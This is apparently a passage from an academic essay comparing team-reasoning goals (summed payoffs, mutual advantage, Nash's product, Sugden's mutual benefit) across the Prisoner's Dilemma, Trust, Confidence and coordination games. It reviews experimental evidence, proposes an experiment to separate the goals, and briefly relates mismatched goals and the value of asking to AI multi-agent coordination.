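These are equal at *q* = 5/8, which gives each player 62.5%. A's expected payoff is 7/8 and B's is 25/8. The probability depends on how one treats the order of moves. Backward reasoning from B's choice implies that B will keep and that A will therefore hold. Both reference points would then be 0, and B would return with probability 5/7.

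Either way, B keeps A's investment fairly often, and the team regards this as part of the plan. The total is 4 whatever B does, so the randomization only moves payoff from A to B, and it does so because B could have had 5. This fits badly with Sugden's idea that B returns the investment to repay A's trust. But his payoff test would not exclude it if extended to expected payoffs, because A gains on average from sending whenever B returns the investment more than a third of the time. Nash's product of gains, measured from 0, is highest when B always returns the investment. The product is then 4, compared with about 2.7 if she returns it with probability 5/8.

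Sugden contrasts the Trust Game with what he calls the Confidence Game. If A holds, both players again get 0. If A sends, B can either return, which gives A 2 and B −2, or keep, which gives A −5 and B 0. By sending, A exposes herself to a heavy loss that B can prevent only by accepting a loss of 2.

Once A has sent, the total payoff is 0 if B returns and −5 if she keeps, so a team that maximizes the total wants B to return. Before A moves, that team is indifferent between A holding and A sending with B returning, because both total 0. If A stood to gain 3 instead of 2, the team would want A to send, even though B would lose by it. The Paretian condition allows A to hold, and it also allows the plan in which A sends and B returns.

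Sugden finds no mutually beneficial practice in the game, because both maximin payoffs are 0 and no outcome gives both players more. B might reasonably see A's expectation of a return as an attempt to exploit her. Some economists have explained B's return in the Trust Game by a dislike of disappointing other people, but that dislike would give her a reason to return here too. Under a theory based on mutual benefit, she would have a reason to return only in the Trust Game.

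In a team that maximizes mutual advantage, A holds. Returning would leave B below the 0 she can guarantee herself, and keeping would leave A below her own guaranteed payoff. Holding has a mutual advantage of 71%, because A avoids a possible loss of 5 and B avoids a possible loss of 2. This result is odd, because A and B have done nothing together. If we measured gains from the maximin payoffs instead, B could not gain anything and the measure would not apply.

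The case against returning is weaker once A has sent. If the payoffs are comparable, B can raise A's payoff by 7 by giving up 2 of her own, and many people would say she should, even if A was foolish to send. Sugden can accept this, because his account implies only that B would be helping A rather than cooperating with her for mutual benefit.

The Principle of Mutual Benefit binds only people who chose to take part, so under it the difference between the games lies in whether B would choose to enter. Neither game, as written, lets her decline. If she could, and everybody knew that people in her position almost always return, she would gain 2 by entering the Trust Game and lose 2 by entering the Confidence Game. A self-interested B would therefore enter the first and decline the second. If she did enter the Confidence Game, the principle would require her to return, and Isoni and colleagues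 would take her choice as a sign that she benefits in some way not included in the payoffs.

### An unequal coordination game

In the last game, Row and Column each choose option A or option B, and neither has to accept a loss. If both choose A, Row gets 10 and Column gets 2. If both choose B, Row gets 6 and Column gets 5. If their choices differ, both get 0.

The payoffs total 12 for A and 11 for B, so a team that adds payoffs chooses A. Best-response reasoning allows every outcome, so both players' reference points are 0. A gives Row 100% of her possible gain and Column 40%, while B gives Row 60% and Column 100%. The mutual advantage is the smaller of the two percentages, 40% for A and 60% for B, so a team that maximizes it chooses B. Randomizing independently would not help, because it would produce mismatches. The Paretian condition ranks both matches above a mismatch but does not rank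 A against B.

Both A and B pass Sugden's test, since each gives both players more than their maximin payoffs of 0. As in Hi-Lo, under his schema the choice between them depends on the players' expectations, whereas the sum and the measure each select one.

The comparison has a simple general form. Let A give Row *a*₁ and Column *a*₂, and let B give them *b*₁ and *b*₂, all positive, with Row preferring A and Column preferring B. The mutual advantage of A is *a*₂/*b*₂, because Column is the one who falls short of her best outcome, and the mutual advantage of B is *b*₁/*a*₁. The team therefore chooses A if *a*₂/*b*₂ > *b*₁/*a*₁, which is the same as

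*a*₁*a*₂ > *b*₁*b*₂.

These are Nash's products of gains, here 20 for A and 30 for B. So in games with two possible matches and nothing for a mismatch, maximizing mutual advantage always leads to the same choice as maximizing Nash's product. Relative utilitarianism, which compares 1 + *a*₂/*b*₂ with 1 + *b*₁/*a*₁, also leads to that choice.

Mutual advantage can differ from a rule that maximizes the payoff of the worst-off player, which Istrate names after the philosopher John Rawls. Istrate describes two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different concerts. One concert gives them 6 and 1, and the other gives them 3 and 2. The first has the higher sum, 7 against 5, but the Rawlsian rule selects the second. The product of the payoffs is 6 for both, so each concert has a mutual advantage of 50%. In another of Istrate's games, the two matches pay (10, 1) and (4, 2). The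 worst-off player does better with (4, 2), but (10, 1) has the higher sum. It also has the higher mutual advantage, 50% against 40%, because its payoff of 1 is already half of the second player's best possible payoff.

### What makes the definitions disagree

The sum of payoffs and mutual advantage can prescribe different choices only when the players disagree about which profile is best. Even then, much of the conflict comes from the exchange rate between the players' payoffs. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each player's payoffs to a common range before adding them, selects joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, returning in the Trust Game, holding in the Confidence Game and B in the coordination game. The measure of mutual advantage selects the same options when the players cannot randomize.

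Chicken is the exception. An even chance of (10, 1) or (1, 10) gives each player an expected payoff of 5.5, more than the 4 they each get from (D, L). A compromise that is worse for everybody than some lottery over the unequal outcomes cannot have the highest weighted sum. It can still have the highest mutual advantage if the players cannot arrange that lottery.

The definitions also disagree because the players cannot share their gains. Karpus and Radzvilas assume that payoffs are not transferable, and that any way of sharing them must be included in the game as a further option. Suppose the payoffs were pounds, the players cared only about their own money, and Row could commit herself to paying Column afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row could defect alone and pay Column 2.5, leaving each with 2.5 instead of the 2 they get from joint cooperation. In the coordination game, they could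 choose A and have Row pay 3.5, for payoffs of 6.5 and 5.5 instead of 6 and 5. Both players would prefer these arrangements to the compromise, so a team that maximizes mutual advantage would no longer choose it. The conflict between the two definitions is therefore most serious when the gains are things like health or free time, which people cannot easily transfer.

Sugden's test and the measure of mutual advantage rarely conflict here, because both protect each player's maximin payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Trust Game, only one profile passes his test, and the measure selects it too unless the players can randomize. The measure is useful for choosing among profiles when several benefit everyone, as in the coordination game.

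These differences arise from using the sum of the players' payoffs, the usual example of a team payoff, so they do not count against Bacharach's general approach. A team of his kind could instead use Nash's product as its team payoff. Without randomization, it would then cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, choose (D, L) in Chicken, return in the Trust Game and choose B in the coordination game.

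| Game | Highest sum | Left open by the Paretian condition | Mutually beneficial practices | Highest mutual advantage, no randomization | Highest mutual advantage, independent randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of 5 | (D, C) | (C, C), (D, C), (C, D) | (C, C) | (C, C): 25% | Column cooperates, Row cooperates with probability 6/7: 36% |
| Chicken | (U, L) and (D, R) tie | (U, L), (D, R), (D, L) | (D, L) | (D, L): 40% | Each gives way with probability 11/14: 43% |
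| Trust Game | Return and keep tie | Return, keep | Return | Return: 40% | A sends, B returns with probability 5/8: 62.5% |
| Confidence Game | Hold and return tie; return once A has sent | Hold, return | None | Hold: 71% | Hold: 71% |
| Unequal coordination | A | A, B | A, B | B: 60% | B: 60% |

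## What experiments show about the goals people pursue

An experiment can show whether people pursue the highest total or mutual advantage only if the two goals lead to different choices in its games. Most experiments on team reasoning do not meet this condition, because researchers designed them to test whether people reason as a team at all. These experiments also pay players in money, which can measure a player's payoff only if she cares solely about her own earnings and is risk-neutral.

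### Games in which the goals agree

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) had 81 people, mostly students, play five games with three strategies each, C, D and E. In every game (E, E) is the only Nash equilibrium, but (C, C) pays both players more. In the first game, for example, (C, C) pays each player £8 and (E, E) pays each £6. A player who expects her partner to choose C can get £9 by choosing D, which leaves her partner with £5. Between 53% and 57% of players chose C in four of the games, and 86% did in the other. In every game at least three quarters of those who chose C expected their partners to choose it too, so they knowingly gave up £1.

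This is good evidence that many people do not simply maximize their own earnings, but it doesn't reveal a team goal. The games are symmetric, and the highest total comes from an outcome that pays both players equally. The lower of two payoffs can't exceed half the total, so no other outcome can give the worse-off player more. The same outcome therefore also has the highest mutual advantage.

Choosing C does not require team reasoning either. A player who took the extra £1 would cost her partner £3 in four of the games and £2 in the other. If she expected her partner to choose C, and cared more than half as much about her partner's money as about her own, she would choose C as an individual.

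Limited reasoning also explains part of the pattern. A player who assumes that her partner picks at random does best with D in the first game, E in the second and fifth, C in the fourth, and either C or D in the third. In the fourth game, 86% chose C. In the other four, between 32% and 46% chose whichever of D and E does better against a random partner, and at most 15% chose the other. A mixture of team reasoners and people who think one step ahead would fit these results well.

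The same 81 people also played four games presented as short stories, and the players received real money. In a story about collecting for charity, 59% chose the option that was best if both players chose it. Only 23% did so in a story about a prize draw, even though joint cooperation raised each player's earnings by £3 in the prize draw and by only £1 in the charity story. This supports Bacharach's view that framing affects whether people think as a team, but it doesn't show what goal they pursue when they do.

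Other experiments use matching games in which every match pays both players equally. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that included such games. In a typical one, a match on any of four options paid each player 10, a match on a fifth paid each player 9, and the labels did not help players tell the options apart. Two players who each pick one of the 10s match only a quarter of the time, so a team does better with the 9. A player who assumes her partner picks at random will choose a 10.

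Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but players in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often, a pattern neither theory predicts. Across all their games, Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and support for a theory of limited reasoning in the other. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) later used games in which some mismatches also paid, so that limited reasoning led players away from the team's best profile. The results favoured team reasoning.

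In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) asked whether people who feel close to their partner are more likely to choose as team reasoners. In their first experiment, 632 students played online with strangers, choosing from sets of cards such as five 10s and a 9. Feeling closer to the partner correlated weakly (0.18) with choosing as a team reasoner would, accounting for about 3% of the variation. This does not show that closeness caused the choices, because the researchers' attempt to create closeness, through shared nationality and "we" language among other things, had no detectable effect on how close people felt.

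Their second experiment paired 220 people in a laboratory with either a friend or a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did (4.5 on the scale compared with 2.2), but made almost the same number of team-reasoning choices (10.0 out of 20 compared with 9.6). The correlation between closeness and these choices was 0.25 among strangers and only 0.07 among friends, perhaps because friends relied on predicting each other instead. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) likewise found that social closeness can help coordination, harm it or leave it unchanged, depending on the game. But when every match pays both players the same, the best outcome for one is also the best for the other, so it makes no difference whether the team tries to maximize the total payoff or the smallest gain.

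### Coordination with unequal payoffs

Games in which matching choices pay the two players unequally could in principle distinguish between the two goals. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, had 126 students in Trento play eighteen such games, without feedback between them. Each player saw three circles showing what she and her partner would get in euros, and the pair earned something only if both chose the same circle. Two circles offered mirror-image payoffs, such as (10, 9) and (9, 10), and the third offered a different pair of payoffs.

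The table shows seven of the games. The reference points for mutual advantage are 0, the value Karpus and Radzvilas would use in these games.

| Mirror-image matches | Third match | Total: mirror images, third | Mutual advantage: mirror images, third | Players choosing the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 9), (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 20, 20 | 82%, 91% | 89% |
| (12, 9), (9, 12) | (11, 10) | 21, 21 | 75%, 83% | 69% |
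| (11, 10), (10, 11) | (12, 9) | 21, 21 | 91% and 83%, 82% | 20% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 19, 18 | 90%, 90% | 69% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10) | (8, 8) | 19, 16 | 90%, 80% | 44% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10) | (9, 8) | 19, 17 | 90%, 80% | 6% |
| (10, 10), (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 20, 18 | 100%, 90% | 13% |

In the second and third games every match totals €21, so the total gives no reason to prefer one to another. Yet 69% of players chose the third match when it was (11, 10), and only 20% when it was (12, 9). Players chose the (11, 10) match most often in its game and the (12, 9) match least often in its game, which is also how mutual advantage ranks them.

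In the game with (12, 9), the measure selects (11, 10) over its mirror image (10, 11), because the first player could have had 12 and the second at most 11. The players showed no such preference, since 52 chose (11, 10) and 49 chose (10, 11). Nash's product fits these choices better, as it is 110 for both of these matches and 108 for (12, 9). A preference for less unequal matches also fits them better than the measure does.

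None of these goals can explain the difference between (9, 8) and (8, 8). With the same mirror-image alternatives, 6% chose (9, 8) and 44% chose (8, 8), although (8, 8) gives the first player less, the second player the same, a lower total and the same mutual advantage. A likelier explanation is that players use equality to coordinate. They can't easily tell (10, 9) from (9, 10), but both can see that only one circle gives equal amounts. Being the only circle with different payoffs is not enough by itself, since only 13% chose (9, 9) over two circles that each paid (10, 10).

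Faillo and colleagues take the results to show that equality makes people more likely to reason as a team. They argue that limited reasoning combined with a dislike of inequality cannot explain why 69% chose (9, 9) over (10, 9) and (9, 10). Such a player would have to prefer 9 for each player to 10 for herself and 9 for her partner, giving up a euro to avoid being ahead. This seems right, but a team that took the risk of a mismatch into account would also choose (9, 8), because picking at random between (10, 9) and (9, 10) gives an expected total of 9.5, compared with 17 from a sure match. Most players evidently didn't reason that way either.

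Faillo and colleagues also summarize an experiment that Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2008. Students in Chicago matched well on the label "Sears Tower" when both players earned the same from either of two matches, but did no better than chance when one match paid one player slightly more and the other match paid the other player slightly more. The two matches were mirror images, so they had the same total payoff and the same mutual advantage. The result shows that a conflict of interest interferes with coordination, but it doesn't show which goal the players had.

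Another of the Chicago games had three slices of a pie, one in a different colour. When matching on a slice paid (6, 5), (5, 6) or, for the odd-coloured slice, (5, 5), 90% chose the odd-coloured one. When that slice paid (7, 5) instead, only 29% chose it, although its total was now the highest of the three and one player had gained without the other losing. That is hard to reconcile with a team that adds payoffs or with one that seeks mutual advantage. Mutual advantage ranks (7, 5) and (6, 5) equal, at 83%, and breaking the tie as the Paretian condition requires would favour (7, 5).

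A later experiment by Zoë Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen used no distinctive labels. Players could match on (6, 7), (7, 6) or an equal split. Everybody chose the equal split when it paid 6 each, and 78% still did when it paid 5 each, which is worse for both players than either of the other matches. The attraction of an equal split in a matching game is therefore poor evidence that people value equality or mutual advantage for its own sake, since they may choose it simply because it is the easiest option to coordinate on.

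Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Sugden and Kei Tsutsui presented similar games as bargaining over objects. In 2013 they reported that players coordinated better than chance even when their interests differed, though not as well as when their interests agreed.

### The Market Trust Game

Isoni and colleagues tested Sugden's Principle of Mutual Benefit, the rule that people who voluntarily enter an interaction should follow its established practice. In their Market Trust Game, an Owner can sell a Buyer something that is worthless to the Owner but worth £9.50 to £13.50 to the Buyer. Delivering it costs the Owner £0.50 to £4.50, and the price is £3 to £11. Both know the price, but each knows only her own cost or value. An honest trade can therefore leave one of them worse off, although it always raises their combined earnings by at least £5.

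Each player first chooses whether to enter, and both get nothing if either stays out. If both enter, the computer either makes them exchange at the same time or makes one go first. If one goes first, the second mover can complete the trade or cheat by keeping what she has received without giving anything in return. Each player knows before entering whether she will be able to cheat, but if she won't, she doesn't know whether her partner will.

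In the experiment, 204 participants played anonymously in groups of four for 60 periods, with a randomly chosen partner and role each period. They traded in a high-reliability market, where exchange was simultaneous 70% of the time, and a low-reliability market, where it was simultaneous 30% of the time. For a player who could not cheat, the probability that the partner could was therefore 18% in the high-reliability market and 54% in the low-reliability market.

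| Decision | High-reliability market | Low-reliability market |
|---|---|---|
| Could not cheat, would gain from honest trade: entered | Owners 70%, Buyers 55% | Owners 45%, Buyers 30% |
| Could not cheat, would lose from honest trade: entered | 3% | 2% |
| Could cheat, would gain from honest trade: entered | Owners 94%, Buyers 93% | Owners 91%, Buyers 91% |
| Could cheat, would lose from honest trade: entered | Owners 41%, Buyers 47% | Owners 46%, Buyers 50% |
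| Could cheat, would gain from honest trade: completed it after entry | Owners 42%, Buyers 32% | Owners 41%, Buyers 33% |
| Could cheat, would lose from honest trade: completed it after entry | 1 of 59 | 2 of 36 |

A purely selfish player who can cheat always enters and always cheats, but many participants behaved differently. Those who would gain from an honest trade completed it in 37% of cases and cheated in the rest. Those who could gain only by cheating stayed out about half the time. Yet people almost never entered to do their partner a favour. As the principle predicts, self-interest decided whether people took part, but once they had entered, some kept to the practice at a cost to themselves.

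The results also bear on whether people try to maximize the total payoff, although Isoni and colleagues did not set out to test this. An Owner who cannot cheat has to deliver, so her entry raises the pair's combined earnings whenever the Buyer enters too. A team that maximizes the total would want her to enter even if she would lose from an honest trade. Owners in this position entered 14 times out of 589. An honest trade never cost them more than £1.50, but they could lose up to £4.50 if the Buyer cheated. Self-interested Owners would also stay out, so this shows only that few people would risk a loss for a larger total.

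Buyers who could cheat, and who would lose from an honest trade, provide a sharper test. A Buyer who enters in this position gets something worth at least £9.50 to her. Whether or not she pays, the combined earnings rise by at least £5, since payment only moves money from one player to the other. Entering therefore serves both her own interest and the total, yet in 78 of 152 cases she stayed out. She could also have entered and paid, losing £0.50 or £1.50 while the Owner gained at least £5.50, but none of the 54 who got the chance to pay did so. The decisions to stay out are the clearest sign in the experiment that people were pursuing something other than the highest total, and they fit a rule against entering where one cannot both benefit and keep to the practice.

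The same reasoning applies to Buyers who would gain from an honest trade. Paying doesn't change the total, yet about a third of them paid. Owners who could cheat were honest more often (42%), and their honesty does raise the total, because there is no surplus until they deliver. But delivery usually costs an Owner much less than the price a Buyer pays, so Owners may have been honest more often simply because honesty cost them less.

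Isoni and colleagues also predicted crowding in, which here means that people with a chance to cheat would be more honest in the market where honest trade was more common. But completion rates were almost identical in the two markets, although participants clearly noticed the difference, since those who couldn't cheat entered much more often in the high-reliability market. One explanation is that participants saw honest trade as a single practice covering both markets. In the formal model, cheating has no moral cost unless more than half of trades are honest, and the proportion was 70% in the high-reliability market, 43% in the low-reliability market and 64% overall. If each market had its own practice, cheating would have had no moral cost in the low-reliability market, yet people were just as honest there.

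Honesty also declined with experience. Owners who could gain from an honest trade completed it 55% of the time in the first 20 periods and 31% in the last 20, while the rate for Buyers fell from 40% to 26%. The norm was therefore real but fairly weak among strangers with no reputation to protect. There was also some evidence that people were more reluctant to cheat when the price was higher and their partner therefore stood to lose more. The size of that loss plays no part in the principle as stated.

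An older experiment by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes showed a similar pattern. One player could divide 10 units of money with another or leave with 9, in which case the other got nothing and never learned of the game. Twenty of 61 left, including 16 who would have shared if they had not been able to leave. Leaving lowers the total and makes the outcome unequal. Dana and colleagues thought people wanted to avoid looking selfish, while Isoni and colleagues suggest that a norm of sharing binds only those who choose to take part.

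None of this supports Karpus and Radzvilas's measure over Sugden's weaker requirement that everybody benefit. A trader who knew only her own cost or value could not work out her partner's share of the possible gain, and pairs were not asked to choose among several beneficial trades. The experiment provides evidence about whether people accept a duty to cooperate for mutual benefit, but little about how they would want to divide that benefit.

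### The identification problem

A player's choice in a game depends on her goal, how she reasons, what she expects of her partner and how much she cares about her partner's earnings. Experimenters see only the choice, so to infer her goal they have to hold the other factors fixed or measure them separately.

The unequal coordination game, where a match on A pays Row and Column £10 and £2 and a match on B pays them £6 and £5, shows how misleading a single choice can be. If both players choose B, they give up £1 of the total, and the obvious conclusion is that they were pursuing mutual advantage. But suppose they dislike inequality in the way that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's well-known model describes. Each player's payoff falls by β for every pound she is ahead and by α for every pound she is behind. The total payoffs are then

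A: (10 − 8β) + (2 − 8α) = 12 − 8(α + β)

B: (6 − β) + (5 − α) = 11 − (α + β).

B has the higher total if α + β is more than 1/7. A team that maximises the sum of payoffs would then choose B, although B has the lower total in pounds. So evidence that people sacrifice money for equality does not refute the sum as a team goal, because the payoffs being added may already include the dislike of inequality.

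It may also make team reasoning unnecessary. If β is above 4/7, Row also prefers B to A, so the game becomes Hi-Lo with B as the better match. A player who assumes that her partner picks at random will then choose B without team reasoning. Altruism can produce the opposite error. Column will prefer A if she cares more than three quarters as much about Row's money as about her own, and this could be mistaken for team reasoning that aims at the highest total.

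The same problem affects the Market Trust Game. A Buyer who stays out when she could cheat may be following the Principle of Mutual Benefit, but she may also dislike leaving the Owner with a loss while she gains £9.50 or more. Paying for what she receives conforms to the principle, but it also makes the outcome more equal and avoids disappointing the Owner. The case for the principle rests on the whole pattern of decisions, especially people's refusal to enter at a loss to give somebody else a large gain. That refusal counts against strong altruism, but less clearly against a dislike of inequality, since entering would often have left the partner far ahead.

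### An experiment that would separate the goals

A better experiment would pay in lottery tickets, each giving a small chance of the same prize. For somebody who obeys expected utility theory and cares only about winning, payoffs are then proportional to tickets, whatever her attitude to risk. The experiment would also use matches whose ranking depends on the goal, and have each person play both roles. Suppose a match on A pays (20, 4), a match on B pays (14, 7), a match on C pays (8, 8), and a mismatch pays nothing. The totals for A, B and C are 24, 21 and 16, and the mutual advantage is 50%, 70% and 40%.

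| What the player does | Choice as Row | Choice as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the highest total | A | A |
| Seeks the highest mutual advantage | B | B |
| Seeks equal payoffs | C | C |
| Assumes a partner who picks at random | A | C |
| Assumes a partner who makes that assumption | C | A |

Researchers would need each person to play both roles to distinguish someone who chose A in both from someone who reasoned only one step ahead. The labels should vary, and B should not always be the obvious compromise.

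B also has the highest product of payoffs, so another game is needed to separate the measure from Nash's product. One option is a matching game in which A pays (10, 8) and B pays (7, 10). The measure selects A in this game, but adding a match on C that pays (1, 16) raises Column's best possible payoff, and the measure then selects B, which scores 62.5% against 50% for A. A still has the highest sum, the highest Nash product and the most equal payoffs. If adding C made many more people choose B in both roles, that would be good evidence for the measure, because few other theories predict it.

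Matching games still have a weakness, because a selfish player who expects her partner to choose B will also choose B. The experiment therefore needs a game in which a player gets less by playing her part, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row gets 5 from defecting alone. The total payoff there is highest at (5, 0), where only Row defects, while joint cooperation at (2, 2) is the goal under mutual advantage without randomization. Participants should state what they expect their partner to do, with a reward for accuracy, and each should also choose privately between (5, 0) and (2, 2) for herself and a passive partner. If someone takes the 5 when she decides alone but cooperates as Row when she expects Column to cooperate, neither selfishness nor a general dislike of inequality explains her choices. A wish to repay Column's cooperation still could, so the experiment would also need a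 version in which a computer makes Column's choice and a person receives Column's payoff.

Sugden's account depends on what people have come to expect, so testing it requires one more comparison. Some groups could first play a matching game with partners who nearly always choose the better of two beneficial options, and others with partners who nearly always choose the worse. Each participant would then join a new group, knowing that its members had the same experience. If people kept to the worse option even after learning that a change would benefit everybody, expectations would explain much of what other theories attribute to a ranking of profiles. To distinguish this from ordinary best-response reasoning, the experimenter would again have to include a practice that each player could gain by breaking.

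## The cost of a mismatch and the choice under uncertainty

A team reasoner trusts her partner to arrive at the same best profile, but a partner with a different team goal may not. Knowing that the partner reasons as a member of the team is not enough because, as Istrate objects, any Pareto-efficient profile can be justified by some team payoff. A difference in team goals often does no harm. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models based on six games, the total payoff, the lowest payoff and Nash's product select the same outcome in 90% of scenarios and differ only in Chicken. But that share depends on the choice of games and does not measure how much payoff is lost in the remaining cases. The calculations below apply the published definitions to this problem and are not results that Bacharach, Sugden, or Karpus and Radzvilas reported.

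### Two kinds of mismatch

In the unequal coordination game, a match on A gives Row 10 and Column 2, a match on B gives them 6 and 5, and a mismatch gives both 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma where Row gets 5 from defecting alone could be called the sacrifice game. In it, joint cooperation gives each player 2, joint defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The table shows what happens in each game if neither player randomizes and each assumes her partner shares her goal.

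| Row's goal | Column's goal | Coordination game | Sacrifice game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | Both play A: 10, 2 | Only Row defects: 5, 0 |
| Sum | Mutual advantage | Row plays A, Column plays B: 0, 0 | Only Row defects: 5, 0 |
| Mutual advantage | Sum | Row plays B, Column plays A: 0, 0 | Both cooperate: 2, 2 |
| Mutual advantage | Mutual advantage | Both play B: 6, 5 | Both cooperate: 2, 2 |

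In the coordination game, any difference in goals leaves both players with nothing. Each would have preferred either matching outcome, and both can see at once that something has gone wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same objective fail to align their actions, from conflict, where their objectives differ. It adds that miscoordination can also occur when agents' objectives overlap substantially but not completely, as in this game.

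The sacrifice game is different because Column cooperates under either goal. If Row adds payoffs, she defects, takes 5 and leaves Column with 0. A Column who also adds payoffs has agreed to this, but one who seeks mutual advantage expected 2 and could have guaranteed herself 1 by defecting. Row cannot tell which kind of Column she is playing with, and the result is the best possible by her own standard, since 5 is the highest total in the game. A Column who sought mutual advantage knows that she has lost out but not why, because a selfish Row would also have defected.

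The reverse mismatch in this game is almost harmless. If Row seeks mutual advantage and Column adds payoffs, both cooperate. The total is 4 instead of 5, and Column gets 2 when she was prepared to accept 0. So the danger of a mismatch depends on which player can gain at the other's expense.

Column can protect herself by defecting, but to decide whether to do so, she needs some estimate of the probability *r* that Row will defect. Cooperating gives her an expected payoff of 2(1 − *r*). If *r* is more than one half, this is less than the 1 she can guarantee herself by defecting. Averaging the mutual advantage of the possible outcomes gives the same threshold, because the average is 25% − 75%*r* for cooperation and −25% + 25%*r* for defection, and these are equal when *r* is one half. If Column instead wants to maximize the total payoff, she should cooperate whatever *r* is, because cooperating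 raises the total from 3 to 4 if Row cooperates and from 2 to 5 if Row defects.

### How likely the partner has to be to play A

In the coordination game, let *p* be the probability that the partner will play A. An agent who judges by the sum expects a total of 12*p* from playing A and 11(1 − *p*) from playing B. She should play A if

12*p* > 11(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* > 11/23, or about 0.48.

An agent who judges by mutual advantage expects 40%*p* from A and 60%(1 − *p*) from B, so she should play A if *p* is above 0.6.

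| Probability that the partner plays A | Expected total from A, from B | Expected mutual advantage from A, from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6, 7.7 | 12%, 42% |
| 0.5 | 6.0, 5.5 | 20%, 30% |
| 0.7 | 8.4, 3.3 | 28%, 18% |

The two definitions lead to different choices only if *p* is between 0.48 and 0.6. Under both, the agent should play B below that range and A above it. So someone who thinks B is the better outcome for the team should still play A if she is 70% sure that her partner will. An agent's belief about her partner usually matters more than her own definition, and mistakes about it lead to larger losses. When *p* is between 0.48 and 0.6, a summing agent who chose by the other definition would lose at most 2.8 units of expected total. She would lose 11 if she played A when her partner was certain to play B.

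The threshold of 0.6 assumes that the agent does not randomize. Karpus and Radzvilas apply their measure to expected payoffs, which implies that an agent who can randomize should do so whenever *p* is between 3/8 and 5/7. At *p* = 0.5, for example, playing A with probability 0.4 gives each player 38% of her possible gain, while playing B for certain gives Row only 30%. Randomizing only causes mismatches when both players know that they are aiming for B, but with an unpredictable partner there will be mismatches anyway, and randomizing spreads the expected gains more evenly. A summing agent never gains by randomizing, though she is indifferent to it when she is exactly at her threshold.

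### What it is worth to ask

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and the agent can ask what her partner has chosen before she makes her own choice. She will then always match it, for an average total of (12 + 11)/2, or 11.5. If she can't ask, her best choice is A, with an expected total of 6. Asking is therefore worth up to 5.5 units of summed payoff. For an agent who judges by mutual advantage, asking raises the expected value from 30% to 50%.

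This is a standard calculation in decision theory. The value of a question is the expected payoff from the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected payoff from the best action now, and a question is worth asking if its value exceeds its cost. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI assistants deciding whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask the user what she meant. The paper contrasts the rule with the common practice of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. If all the payoffs in the coordination game were a hundredth as large, the agent would be just as unsure, but asking would be worth only 0.055.

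An answer is also worth less if the agent is already fairly sure or the answer is unreliable. At *p* = 0.9, a perfect answer is worth 1.1. At *p* = 0.5, an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 3.2. Asking what the partner will do is better than asking what her goal is, since a partner who thinks A is best may still play B if she expects the other player to play B.

A question has value only if some answer would change what the agent does, and in the sacrifice game this rule has a troubling result. Column cooperates under either goal, so a Row who maximizes the summed payoff will defect whatever she learns about Column's goal. She has no reason to ask about it, even though she would cause Column's loss, unless she cares whether Column agreed to it. Column, who might bear the loss, does have a reason to ask what Row will do. If Column seeks mutual advantage and thinks Row is equally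 likely to cooperate or defect, finding out Row's choice raises the average mutual advantage from −12.5% to 12.5%.

### When both players add payoffs

Players who share a definition can still fail to match. Suppose both add payoffs but count each unit of Column's payoff as *w* units of Row's. A is then worth 10 + 2*w* and B is worth 6 + 5*w*, so A has the higher sum only if *w* is below 4/3. If Row uses a weight of 1 and Column uses 1.5, Row plays A, Column plays B, and both get 0. This can happen even if neither is biased towards themselves. Row may add the payoffs as written, while Column first rescales them as relative utilitarianism requires, which gives Column's payoff a weight of 2.

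Even a small disagreement about the weight can make two players miss both matches. With a weight of 1.3, A is worth 12.6 and B 12.5, so a player with that weight chooses A, while a player with a weight of 1.4 values A at 12.8 and B at 13 and chooses B. Both players see little difference in value between the matches, and if they talked about their values in general terms, they would probably conclude that they agreed.

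Mutual advantage requires a reference point, though not an exchange rate. If Row measures gains from the maximin payoffs in the High Maximin game and Column measures them from the worst rationalizable payoffs, Row aims for (U, L) and Column for (D, R). They reach (U, R), where each gets 0, although Row could have guaranteed herself 9. This problem doesn't arise in the coordination game if the players cannot randomize, because all three of Karpus and Radzvilas's reference points are then 0.

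### Circumspect team reasoning

Bacharach's formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma deals with a related doubt, whether the partner reasons as a team member at all. It is based on circumspect team reasoning. Gold and Sugden distinguish this from restricted team reasoning, in which the team members know who is not taking part and choose the best plan given what those people will do.

Gold and Sugden compare such a team to an underground organization whose recruits all swear the same oath. A recruit may not know who the other members are, but she knows what they have sworn. Similarly, a circumspect team reasoner doesn't know whether her partner is a team member, but she knows what every member wants. If the members' goals differ, the assumption that they all want to maximize the same function *U* is false, whatever the value of ω, the probability that a player is a team member.

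The lecture course *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency* (Pacuit and Roy 2010) presents a general version in which each player has a type, which is the team she reasons for. Everybody knows the probabilities of the types, and each team has a payoff function and a plan for its members. In the course's example, two co-authors can each work hard or do the minimum, and each has a one-third chance of thinking as a member of the pair. The pair's expected payoff is 5/3 if the plan is for both to work hard when they think as members, 4/3 if it is for only one to do so, and 1 if it is for neither.

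In this model, teams differ only in their members, so the pair can have only one goal. To represent doubt about the goal, the model would have to allow two teams with the same possible members, one that adds payoffs and one that seeks mutual advantage. This modest extension fits Bacharach's original article, which treats which team an agent reasons for as a matter of probability.

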